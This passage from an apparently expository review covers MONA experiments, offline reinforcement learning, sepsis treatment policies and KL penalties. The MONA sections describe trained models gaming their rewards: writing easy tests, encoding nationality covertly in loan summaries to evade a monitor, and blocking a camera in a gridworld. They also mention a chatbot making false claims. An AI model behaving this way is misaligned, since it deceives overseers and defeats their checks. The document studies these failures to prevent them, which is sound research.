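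Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the reward that the model could influence than MONA did, but its programs did badly on the reliable tests, where MONA's did better. Models tried easy tests during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

Filan asked why the model trained with MONA didn't write easy tests anyway, since a correct easy test should earn as much as a correct hard one. Lindner thinks the rating model, though told to check correctness, also scored more thorough tests slightly higher. The team did not run a version that scored correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore have depended on a labeller with a vague sense that the easy tests were poor, though the labeller would not have had to recognise the trick.

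### Loan decisions

In the second task, the same language model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any reference in the summary to the applicant's nationality.

The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that used it could average 1.

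Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor, so the summaries must have carried hidden information about nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application to check this, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

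The monitor may not have caused the concealment. The researchers later found that in one run they had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that the model's earlier safety training had already made it less likely to mention nationality openly.

MONA's result was also partly luck. Its second step still rewards a model for using any trace of nationality in a summary, and Lindner told Filan that stronger training on that step alone might teach the model to use such traces. The training also didn't reward summaries for including useful facts. The model could repeat everything relevant because the applications were short and the summaries could be any length. With long applications and short summaries, Lindner would expect MONA to do worse unless the approval also took usefulness into account.

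### A camera that the agent can block

The third task tested longer plans in a 4-by-4 grid. The agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the run ended when it detected a box going in. Each box in the hole gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.01. An agent could cheat by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. A run lasted at most 50 steps, so the reward for the second box was always larger than the penalty for the extra steps.

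To calculate approval, the researchers first trained a policy that pushed in just one box. They then scored each action by how well this policy would do afterwards. Blocking the camera didn't help the policy push in its one box, so the action earned no extra approval.

The contrast was almost total in the version with a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

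| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures overstate how reliably ordinary training leads to hacking. Farquhar and colleagues ran it three times and plotted the run with the highest measured reward. In one run, the agent never learned to block the camera, so 91.5 per cent can't be the average of all three. Heath repeated an earlier version of the experiment that used a table of values instead of a neural network, but did not retrain the networks behind these figures.

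Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always cheated, to test whether MONA had succeeded only because the policy never found the trick. Training removed the cheating and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch.

The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent optimised before relying on approval. With accurate approval, one step was enough, and the agent began to cheat once the horizon was long enough for it to gain reward by blocking the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it could still do so without cheating over a range of horizons. Random errors are a mild test, however, because a person who misjudges the same kind of action every time could train the agent to repeat the mistake.

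### When approval came from running a policy forward

Checking what would really happen seems a natural way to improve the labeller's predictions. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. Training was still myopic, but they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each new summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The hidden use of nationality returned, and decisions changed when the researchers changed the nationality on an application. The copy of the model that made the decisions never changed, so the model being trained could no longer benefit by cooperating with its own later training. But it could learn to write summaries that led the copy to the rewarded decision. Short-sighted training alone therefore did not prevent the multi-step hack, and the approval also had to be independent of the result.

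Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval in rough order from safest to least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The labeller predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans that the labeller could not carry out |
| The labeller predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Limited by what the labeller can understand |
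| A stronger predictor, such as a betting market, makes the forecast | May foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a trick |
| The labeller finishes the task, for real or in a simulator | The agent can lead the labeller into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

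They expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases. A labeller who would leave the warehouse robot idle in an open corridor would give clearing an approval of 0 under the first source, so the robot would deliver the single parcel. Under the second, the labeller could give clearing a 3, expecting the robot to make the three deliveries. The third source can fail in the loan task, because traders in a betting market might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward. The labeller would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

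### Observed or predicted consequences

Maturation, in which the agent's earlier policies finish each clip, resembles the frozen-copy experiment. The policy in training can't rely on its own later improvements, but it can choose a first action that leads the earlier policies to a result the labeller wrongly likes.

Frye and Feige's garden shows how this could happen, because every plant looks watered to an agent standing in the bucket. A person who judges one-step clips through the agent's camera prefers those in which the agent steps into the bucket from an adjacent cell, so $\pi_1$ learns to do that. With two-step clips, $\pi_2$ learns to walk to that cell, because $\pi_1$ will then enter the bucket. Each further stage can attract the agent from one step further away. A labeller who judged these actions before they were taken, and knew that the bucket watered nothing, would approve none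 of them.

Maturation has some protection that the loan experiment lacked, because the labeller sees the whole clip and can reject one that contains an obviously strange step. In the loan experiment, the frozen copy supplied only a result. But maturation works by lengthening the clips, and in the camera task a longer horizon made cheating worthwhile. Before using longer clips, a designer should check whether labellers can recognise a manipulated result in them.

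Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The bucket could not fool Frye and Feige's programmed labeller, and the frozen-copy experiment used only one two-step task, with no person watching.

Hindsight feedback discourages false claims like those of Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot, but MONA does not. The chatbot could make such a claim within a single answer, and a rater who believed it would expect a good purchase to follow. For very capable future systems, Farquhar and colleagues still prefer feedback based on predicted consequences. They would address deception within a single step in other ways, such as giving labellers AI assistance to judge work they could not judge alone.

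Whether to show the labeller the outcome may depend on how many actions the agent takes. An agent that gives a single answer cannot take a later action to complete a trick, so showing the outcome adds less risk than it would in a long task. But the agent can still influence the outcome through the user.

As a compromise for agents that act on a computer, Farquhar and colleagues suggest showing the labeller the immediate result of an action, such as the page that a click opens, but nothing later. This should let the labeller catch simple errors, like clicking the wrong link, while giving the agent little opportunity to pursue a longer plan.

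### Can myopic training produce a far-sighted agent?

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training does not in itself prevent dangerous long-term behaviour. Part of his argument is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be the total score that a myopically trained agent receives for an action, and $s'$ the situation that follows. Now define a reward

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

$M$ gives the optimal action values for ordinary reinforcement learning on $R$, so the same actions are best under both kinds of training.

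In the warehouse example without discounting, a labeller whose scores are exact gives clearing a 3 and the deliveries beyond it 3, 2 and 1. The formula then gives clearing a reward of 3 − 3 = 0 and each delivery a reward of 1, which are the original rewards. An agent that benefits from planning under ordinary training can also benefit from planning when it has to work out which action will earn the most approval, so myopic training may produce an agent that plans far ahead.

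But the equivalent reward may differ from the one the designer would have written. In the camera task, the approval gives no credit for getting into position to push in a second box. The formula turns this into a penalty for getting into position, which cancels the later reward of 1 for the box (ignoring the small penalty for each step). Ordinary training uses the designer's reward, which doesn't penalise getting into position. MONA's benefit comes from replacing that reward with the labeller's judgement, so it depends on the labeller not being fooled.

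Filan asked Lindner about Ngo's example of how a labeller might be fooled, in which an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the labeller imagines the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI, and approves the paragraph because the imagined propaganda is persuasive. Lindner agreed that a policy like this could receive the most approval, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it, because its early steps would usually look odd or unhelpful to the labeller and so get less approval than ordinary good work.

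Filan pointed out that the danger arises when a labeller foresees a plan's good result but not the bad means of achieving it. A labeller who can't foresee the result gives the plan no special approval, and one who foresees both the result and the means rejects it. For example, a labeller might correctly predict that a new company structure will make large profits without realising that the profits will come from fraud. Lindner thinks people rarely foresee the result without the means, but accepts that a betting market could produce such a prediction.

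An agent might also have long-term goals from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could use a single step to commit itself to a plan for later steps, even though MONA's training doesn't reward this.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed each test and its expected answer instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long programs. They argue that one-step hacks are easier to find because the agent has fewer ways to deceive in a single step, but an agent can still tell a persuasive lie in one step.

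The method will also miss good actions that the labeller can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. The researchers think MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move, because the move's value depended on consequences that people had not foreseen.

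This may overstate the loss. Filan noted that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and people can often judge a move they would never have thought of. He proposed training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far the new program surpasses it. This experiment would quantify the loss in a game where the true result is easy to check.

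The performance difference lemma implies that MONA does at least as well as an expert if approval is based on that expert's exact values. However, extending the horizon doesn't always improve on this. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a choice between two paths.

| Path | First reward | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

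Without approval, agents that look one or three steps ahead take the upper path, while an agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. A short-sighted agent can likewise take the first step of a reward hack if that step looks good for another reason. The researchers therefore don't guarantee that MONA prevents all multi-step hacking.

### Learning the approval from data

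In the camera task, the approval came from a policy that could already do the task. A real designer would more often have to learn the approval from examples. Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded behaviour, one to predict the probability that an action would lead to the intended result and the other to predict the probability that it would lead to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

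The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and reports only one training run. Longer training might have made the agent competent, or taught it to exploit errors in the classifiers.

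The classifiers also had the advantage of being trained on recorded examples in which somebody had identified the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases in which the labeller can't recognise the cheating.

### Chatbot ratings and the size of a step

Developers already train chatbots in a similar way. In RLHF, people usually judge one answer at a time, and training raises the expected rating of that answer without counting the rest of the conversation. Lindner told Filan that this is already "kind of MONA". The difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning matters when an agent takes many actions, such as searching files, running programs and then writing a report. Ordinary reinforcement learning would train all of these actions on the final result, while MONA would train each one on its immediate reward and on how promising it looked at the time.

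Scoring every step does not by itself make a method myopic. In the programming and loan tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning also used a score for each step, but it optimised the sum of the scores and learned to hack. Many methods known as process supervision score a language model's individual reasoning steps and then optimise the total, so they keep the same incentive to hack.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. If the programming model had written its tests and its program in a single step, writing easy tests would have been a one-step hack, which MONA would not have prevented. If steps are very small, such as single mouse clicks, a labeller may be unable to tell whether one is useful.

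Lindner recommends making each step as long as possible without enabling the agent to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan people could not reverse. For example, a designer might let a research agent work for an hour and have somebody judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging its results. To choose the length, the designer should work out what harm the agent could do in that time and test how well labellers detect planted mistakes in work of that length.

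A designer can also keep the steps short, let the agent optimise over several of them, and use the labeller's approval to account for what follows. This makes up for some of the labeller's errors, as looking ahead did for errors in estimated values, but it also lets the agent carry out longer tricks. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the camera task so that the agent needed more boxes to block the view, longer horizons became safe. In practice, a designer won't know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so the horizon has to be a cautious guess.

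In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying closer monitoring before MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for cases in which even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Training an agent against an imperfect monitor can teach it to avoid detection, which they compared to a weak antibiotic leaving resistant bacteria alive.

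Their experiments with language models had only two steps. Lindner said the team had wanted more realistic tasks, but the agents available when the project began were not capable enough to learn from them. He expected such experiments to be much easier by mid-2025. These experiments would need to measure both hacking and useful work, since an agent can avoid hacking by achieving nothing.

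## Learning long-run value from recorded actions without new trials

Recorded runs can compensate for a labeller's poor foresight because they show what followed each action. Offline reinforcement learning (RL) uses these records to estimate the long-run values of actions, then trains a policy on the estimates without new trials. Behaviour cloning needs only situations and actions, but offline RL also needs the reward for each action and the situation that came next.

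### Joining partial records

Suppose the warehouse has records of ten runs from the start point. In eight of them, the robot delivers the one parcel within reach. In the other two, it clears the corridor and then stops. In an eleventh recorded run, the robot starts in a corridor that is already clear and delivers three parcels. No record shows a robot clearing the corridor and then delivering a parcel.

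A robot trained by behaviour cloning copies the most common action at the start point, so it delivers. Cloning only the highest-earning runs doesn't help, because the designer would discard the two clearing runs, which earned nothing, and the eleventh record contains no action at the start point.

Q-learning, a standard way to learn action values, repeatedly applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

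where $s'$ is the situation that followed. Without discounting, the values settle as follows.

| Situation | Action | Reward | Best value afterwards | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor, one parcel left | Deliver | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear corridor, two left | Deliver | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clear corridor, three left | Deliver | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Start point | Clear | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Start point | Deliver | 1 | 0 | 1 |

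The robot now clears the corridor, although every recorded run that did so earned nothing. Researchers call this stitching. It works because the update values the corridor by the best action the robot can take there, rather than by what the recorded robots usually did. Two of the three recorded robots stopped there and earned nothing, and the third earned 3, so the average was 1. A single round of improvement on their behaviour would therefore give clearing a value of 1, the same as delivering.

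Stitching also requires the corridor to be the same in both records. If the robots stopped because the parcels were gone, and the records don't show this, the method will predict three deliveries that can't happen.

### Actions that nobody tried

The records don't include a robot crossing the stairwell, so the network can't learn from them that crossing is worth −10. It still estimates a value for crossing, based on similar actions in the records. If that estimate is 5, the robot will prefer crossing to clearing. The update also uses the highest estimate among the possible actions, so the error spreads to every situation that leads to the start point.

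In ordinary RL, an agent can try an action and correct its estimate of that action's value. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an offline learner cannot do this. Offline training keeps the robot from falling while it learns, but the finished policy may still send it down the stairwell once it is deployed.

Their remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the usual squared error. One version minimises

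$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $y$ is the right-hand side of the Q-learning update, $\hat\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of records of situation $s$ that have action $a$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest action value in situation $s$, so the penalty is large when an action has a much higher value than the recorded actions.

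The penalty lowers an action's value if the action's share of $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ is larger than its share of the records, and raises it if the share is smaller. The table shows one training step on the penalty alone, with $\alpha$ and the step size both equal to 1.

| Action at the start point | Estimated value | Share of the sum | Share of the records | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | +0.78 |
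| Clear | 3 | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| Cross the stairwell | 5 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the squared error as an anchor for recorded actions. If the penalty moves the value of delivering far from 1, the squared error pulls it back. Crossing has no recorded result, so no squared error counters the penalty, and its value keeps falling.

The designer has to choose $\alpha$ carefully. If the value of the open corridor stays at 3 and each action has its own adjustable value, training ends with these estimates:

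| $\alpha$ | Deliver | Clear | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 2.68 | Clear |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.44 | Clear |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.06 | Deliver |

Above about 1.07, the penalty outweighs the benefit of clearing and the robot goes back to the most common action. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a related weakness in two simulated walking and running tasks, where CQL did worse as the share of random behaviour in the records rose.

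Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is very probably no higher than its true value. This guarantee applies to the policy's average value, not to the value of each action, which is why the estimate for delivering can exceed its true value of 1. The proof also assumes that every action appears in the records, so strictly it doesn't cover a stairwell that nobody has crossed. In their experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. But it lowers the estimated values of good untried actions as well as dangerous ones, because it can't tell them apart.

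### When value learning beats cloning

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on tasks where the total reward for a run has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for success.

If all the records come from an expert, and the robot will start where the expert started, cloning is hard to beat. A cloned policy goes wrong in situations the expert never visited, and the recorded rewards provide no information about those situations. In a set of small grid worlds, cloning did best under these conditions.

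Offline RL did much better in the same grid worlds when the starting positions changed after training. In theory it can also outperform cloning when only a few decisions are critical. For example, a robot crossing an open room can take many routes to the door, but has to steer precisely through the doorway. Cloning uses data to copy the expert's route across the room, while offline RL can learn that many routes are equally good. This advantage disappears along a cliff edge, where every step is critical.

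The largest gains came from imperfect records of long tasks. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective length of a task. If the records cover the best route well, the paper's upper bound on offline RL's shortfall grows as $\sqrt{H}$, while the bound for cloning the same amount of expert data grows as $H$. However, the $\sqrt{H}$ bound is very loose, because no policy can lose more than 1 when the total reward is at most 1, and $\sqrt{H}$ is never below 1. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

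The table gives success rates, in per cent, for some of the simulated tasks. The offline RL method is CQL, and the noisy records include failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert records | CQL untuned, expert records | CQL tuned, expert records | CQL, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
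| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |

With noisy records, CQL beat cloning by 59 points on the first task (40 steps) and by 71 points on the third (80 steps). On seven Atari games with noisy records, CQL also beat a method that improves on the recorded behaviour only once.

Tuning made a large difference. Without it, CQL did worse than cloning in five of the six rows. The tuning used only the records, so a designer can do the same without new trials. To produce the noisy records, though, somebody has to make the failed attempts, which in the warehouse could mean recording a fall.

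### Does it hold up over long tasks?

Q-learning calculates the value estimate for each step from the estimate for the next step, so an error near the end of a task can spread back to the beginning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data solves this problem. They trained one cloning method and three offline RL methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

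None of the four methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent as the data grew. Increasing one method's network to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but was not enough. The researchers made the tasks easier to learn by removing camera images and ensuring that the records covered the necessary behaviour, so a real robot would face further difficulties.

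To isolate the cause, they built a simulated combination lock. At each position one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up $n$ recorded rewards before relying on an estimate:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a').$$

With $n = 64$, a lock with 4,096 positions needs a chain of about 64 estimates instead of 4,096. The ordinary version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Its values were much further from the truth, even though consecutive estimates agreed about equally well in both versions. Its errors also grew with distance from the end, and larger networks and slower training did little to reduce them.

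Longer stretches also improved results on several of the robot tasks, as did splitting the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses actions to reach it. SHARSA, which combines both ideas, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it didn't master them all.

But adding up rewards over longer stretches can prevent stitching. In the warehouse records, two robots cleared the corridor and then stopped. With $n = 2$, the update gives clearing the value 0 that those robots earned, and the trained robot goes back to delivering. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these methods assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from stretches of fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one,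 even with unlimited data.

Two later methods vary how far ahead the learner looks. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, train the learner to choose this distance and an intermediate goal to aim for. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) trains a model to predict the situation any number of steps ahead, and caps that number to keep training stable. The first method outperformed its competitors across 50 simulated tasks and the second across 100. Long tasks are a serious difficulty for offline RL, but these results show that better methods can reduce it.

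### Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Intensive care is an obvious use for offline RL because doctors can't let a program experiment with doses on patients. One example is sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy on records from 17,083 intensive care admissions, keeping a fifth for validation. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, and the policy chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. To avoid overvaluing rare treatments, they excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. On 79,073 admissions from other hospitals,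 they estimated an average return of 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

The main criticism concerns that estimate. Nobody had treated patients with the policy, so the researchers had to infer its results from patients whom doctors had treated. The usual technique, importance sampling, gives each patient the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

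If the policy recommends only one treatment at each step, a single disagreement with the doctor reduces the patient's weight to 0. Suppose the policy and the doctor agree 68 per cent of the time, independently at each step. Over 13 steps, the average stay, only about 26 of 3,855 patients would have a weight above 0.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues found almost exactly this with a similar policy of their own. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted toward the evaluation, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

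Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid zero weights by assuming that their policy followed its own recommendation 99 per cent of the time. But if the remaining 1 per cent is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, a single disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. A few patients can therefore still dominate the estimate.

Gottesman and colleagues found that, with one form of importance sampling, never giving either treatment seemed to be the best policy. This was because the estimate used only patients whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the rarely tried alternative looked better.

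Komorowski and colleagues had also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses can appear to save lives.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician and compared its predictions with patients' notes. For one group of patients with mostly normal measurements, the model recommended a large dose of fluids and a vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that combination in 6 of 632 cases, just enough to pass a filter set at five. One patient in this group was recovering well from heart surgery. Some of the model's simulations predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours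 of receiving vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. For another patient, every simulation predicted survival, but the patient had died, and the notes described advanced lung cancer.

*ABC'S of AI*, a commentary for clinicians, describes a 2025 study that developed a policy for when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected that following the policy would cut the odds of death by 19 per cent. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used CQL to choose steroid doses and checked the policy on a second database. Both studies rely on past records, so neither shows what happens when doctors follow its policy.

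### Choosing a method and testing the policy

A practitioner with expert records and no rewards should use cloning. Offline RL is worth considering when the records contain rewards, mistakes or partial successes. The records must also include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result, such as how ill a hospital patient was or whether any parcels were left in the warehouse. Each good action has to appear somewhere in the records, but the good actions need not all appear in the same run. The records should also show whether the task ended or only the recording stopped, because the update gives everything after the end of a task a value of 0.

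Before anyone uses the policy, the practitioner can test it without new trials:

1. Count how often each recommended action appears in similar situations, and send rare ones to an expert.
2. Work out how many records effectively contribute to the estimate of the policy's return. A database of thousands may provide only a few dozen.
3. Apply the same evaluation to policies that are obviously bad, such as acting at random or doing nothing. If they score well, the evaluation isn't reliable.
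4. Retrain with different random settings. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped their patients this way, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatments.
5. Ask experts to compare the predicted and actual course of events where the policy is most unusual or promises the largest improvement.

A cloned policy is a useful baseline for offline RL, which carries an extra risk of overvaluing actions. That risk isn't justified unless offline RL clearly beats the cloned policy in a simulator or a reliable evaluation.

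In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues expect learning from records to be most reliable when it refines existing practice. For the warehouse robot, clearing the corridor and then delivering combines two things that robots have already done, but crossing the stairwell would be new.

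## Adding reinforcement learning after imitation

Recorded runs contain only what somebody has already tried. A policy can go beyond them only by making its own attempts, and developers usually train it to imitate first. Language model companies work in this order, and robotics researchers increasingly do too.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behaviour cloning on chosen demonstrations, then teaches it to answer questions or use tools. In the last stage, the model writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of people's preferences or a program that checks the answer.

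### What each stage contributes

*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as introducing new behaviour and RL as refining it. RL can only strengthen what the policy already does some of the time. If the warehouse robot clears the corridor with probability 0.3, it will do so about once every three runs. With probability 0.001, it will need 1,000 runs on average to do so once, and with probability 0 it never will.

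In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) skipped the imitation stage and applied RL directly to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on a card game. Every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer. They note that DeepSeek had managed without the imitation stage on a different model. Too much imitation also caused problems. When they started RL from a heavily over-trained model, it kept applying the rule from its demonstrations, and RL could not restore its performance under a new rule.

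Mathematically, the two stages are closer than they look. Sabbaghi and colleagues write the SFT gradient for a demonstrated answer $y^*$ as an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y^*\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

The imitation gradient is a policy gradient with a reward of $1/\pi(y^*\mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration and 0 for anything else. When the demonstration shows clearing, the reward is 3.3 for a robot that already clears with probability 0.3, and 1,000 for one that clears with probability 0.001. Unlikely demonstrations therefore have the strongest effect on the policy, which helps to teach something new but can also move the policy far from where it started.

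### A penalty for moving away

During the RL stage, designers often subtract a penalty for departing from the imitated policy $\pi_0$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is 0 when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers the old one rarely gave. The derivation of DPO starts from the best policy under this objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this policy as the old one tilted exponentially by the reward, which weights each answer's old probability by $e^{R/\beta}$.

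Suppose a warehouse robot has learned by imitation a policy that chooses delivering with probability 0.6, clearing with probability 0.3 and crossing the stairwell with probability 0.1. The reward is the total for the run, which is 1 for delivering, 3 for clearing and −10 for crossing the stairwell.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Deliver | Clear | Cross | Average return | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
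| Imitated policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | under one in a million | 2.57 | 0.54 |

With the correct reward, a weaker penalty gives a better robot. But if a faulty sensor records each crossing as +10, the robot crosses 14 per cent of the time at $\beta=20$, 37 per cent at $\beta=5$ and 99.7 per cent at $\beta=1$. The designer therefore has to set a stronger penalty when the reward is less reliable.

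*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the KL divergence has one strong safety property. If an action has probability 0 under $\pi_0$, any policy that takes it has an infinite penalty. The paper contrasts this with limiting the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, which is what the designer wanted to prevent.

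### Where the penalty fails

The weakness is that $\pi_0$ is only an imitation of a trustworthy demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never crosses the stairwell, but the imitation crosses it 10 per cent of the time. A policy that also crosses it 10 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

More demonstrations would correct this particular error. Cohen and colleagues argue that a deeper one remains, even for an ideal imitator that weighs every possible explanation of the demonstrations and favours simple ones. Their argument runs as follows:

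1. Take any explanation of how the demonstrator behaves. Now add a clause: "but after event E, do whatever earns the most reward".
2. If E has never happened, both versions fit the demonstrations equally well.
3. The imitator can prefer the original only because it is shorter. If the clause adds 20 bits, the longer version keeps at least $2^{-20}$ of the original's weight.
4. An RL agent can wait for E and then act as the longer version predicts. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it goes on acting that way.

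The policy may act this way even if the demonstrator never would. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe limit extremely slowly. Real models are not ideal imitators, so the theorem does not directly predict their behaviour.

To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, served as both the student and $\pi_0$. The agent received a reward for each student reply based on how positive the reply sounded. The agent's architecture limited the total divergence over a 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

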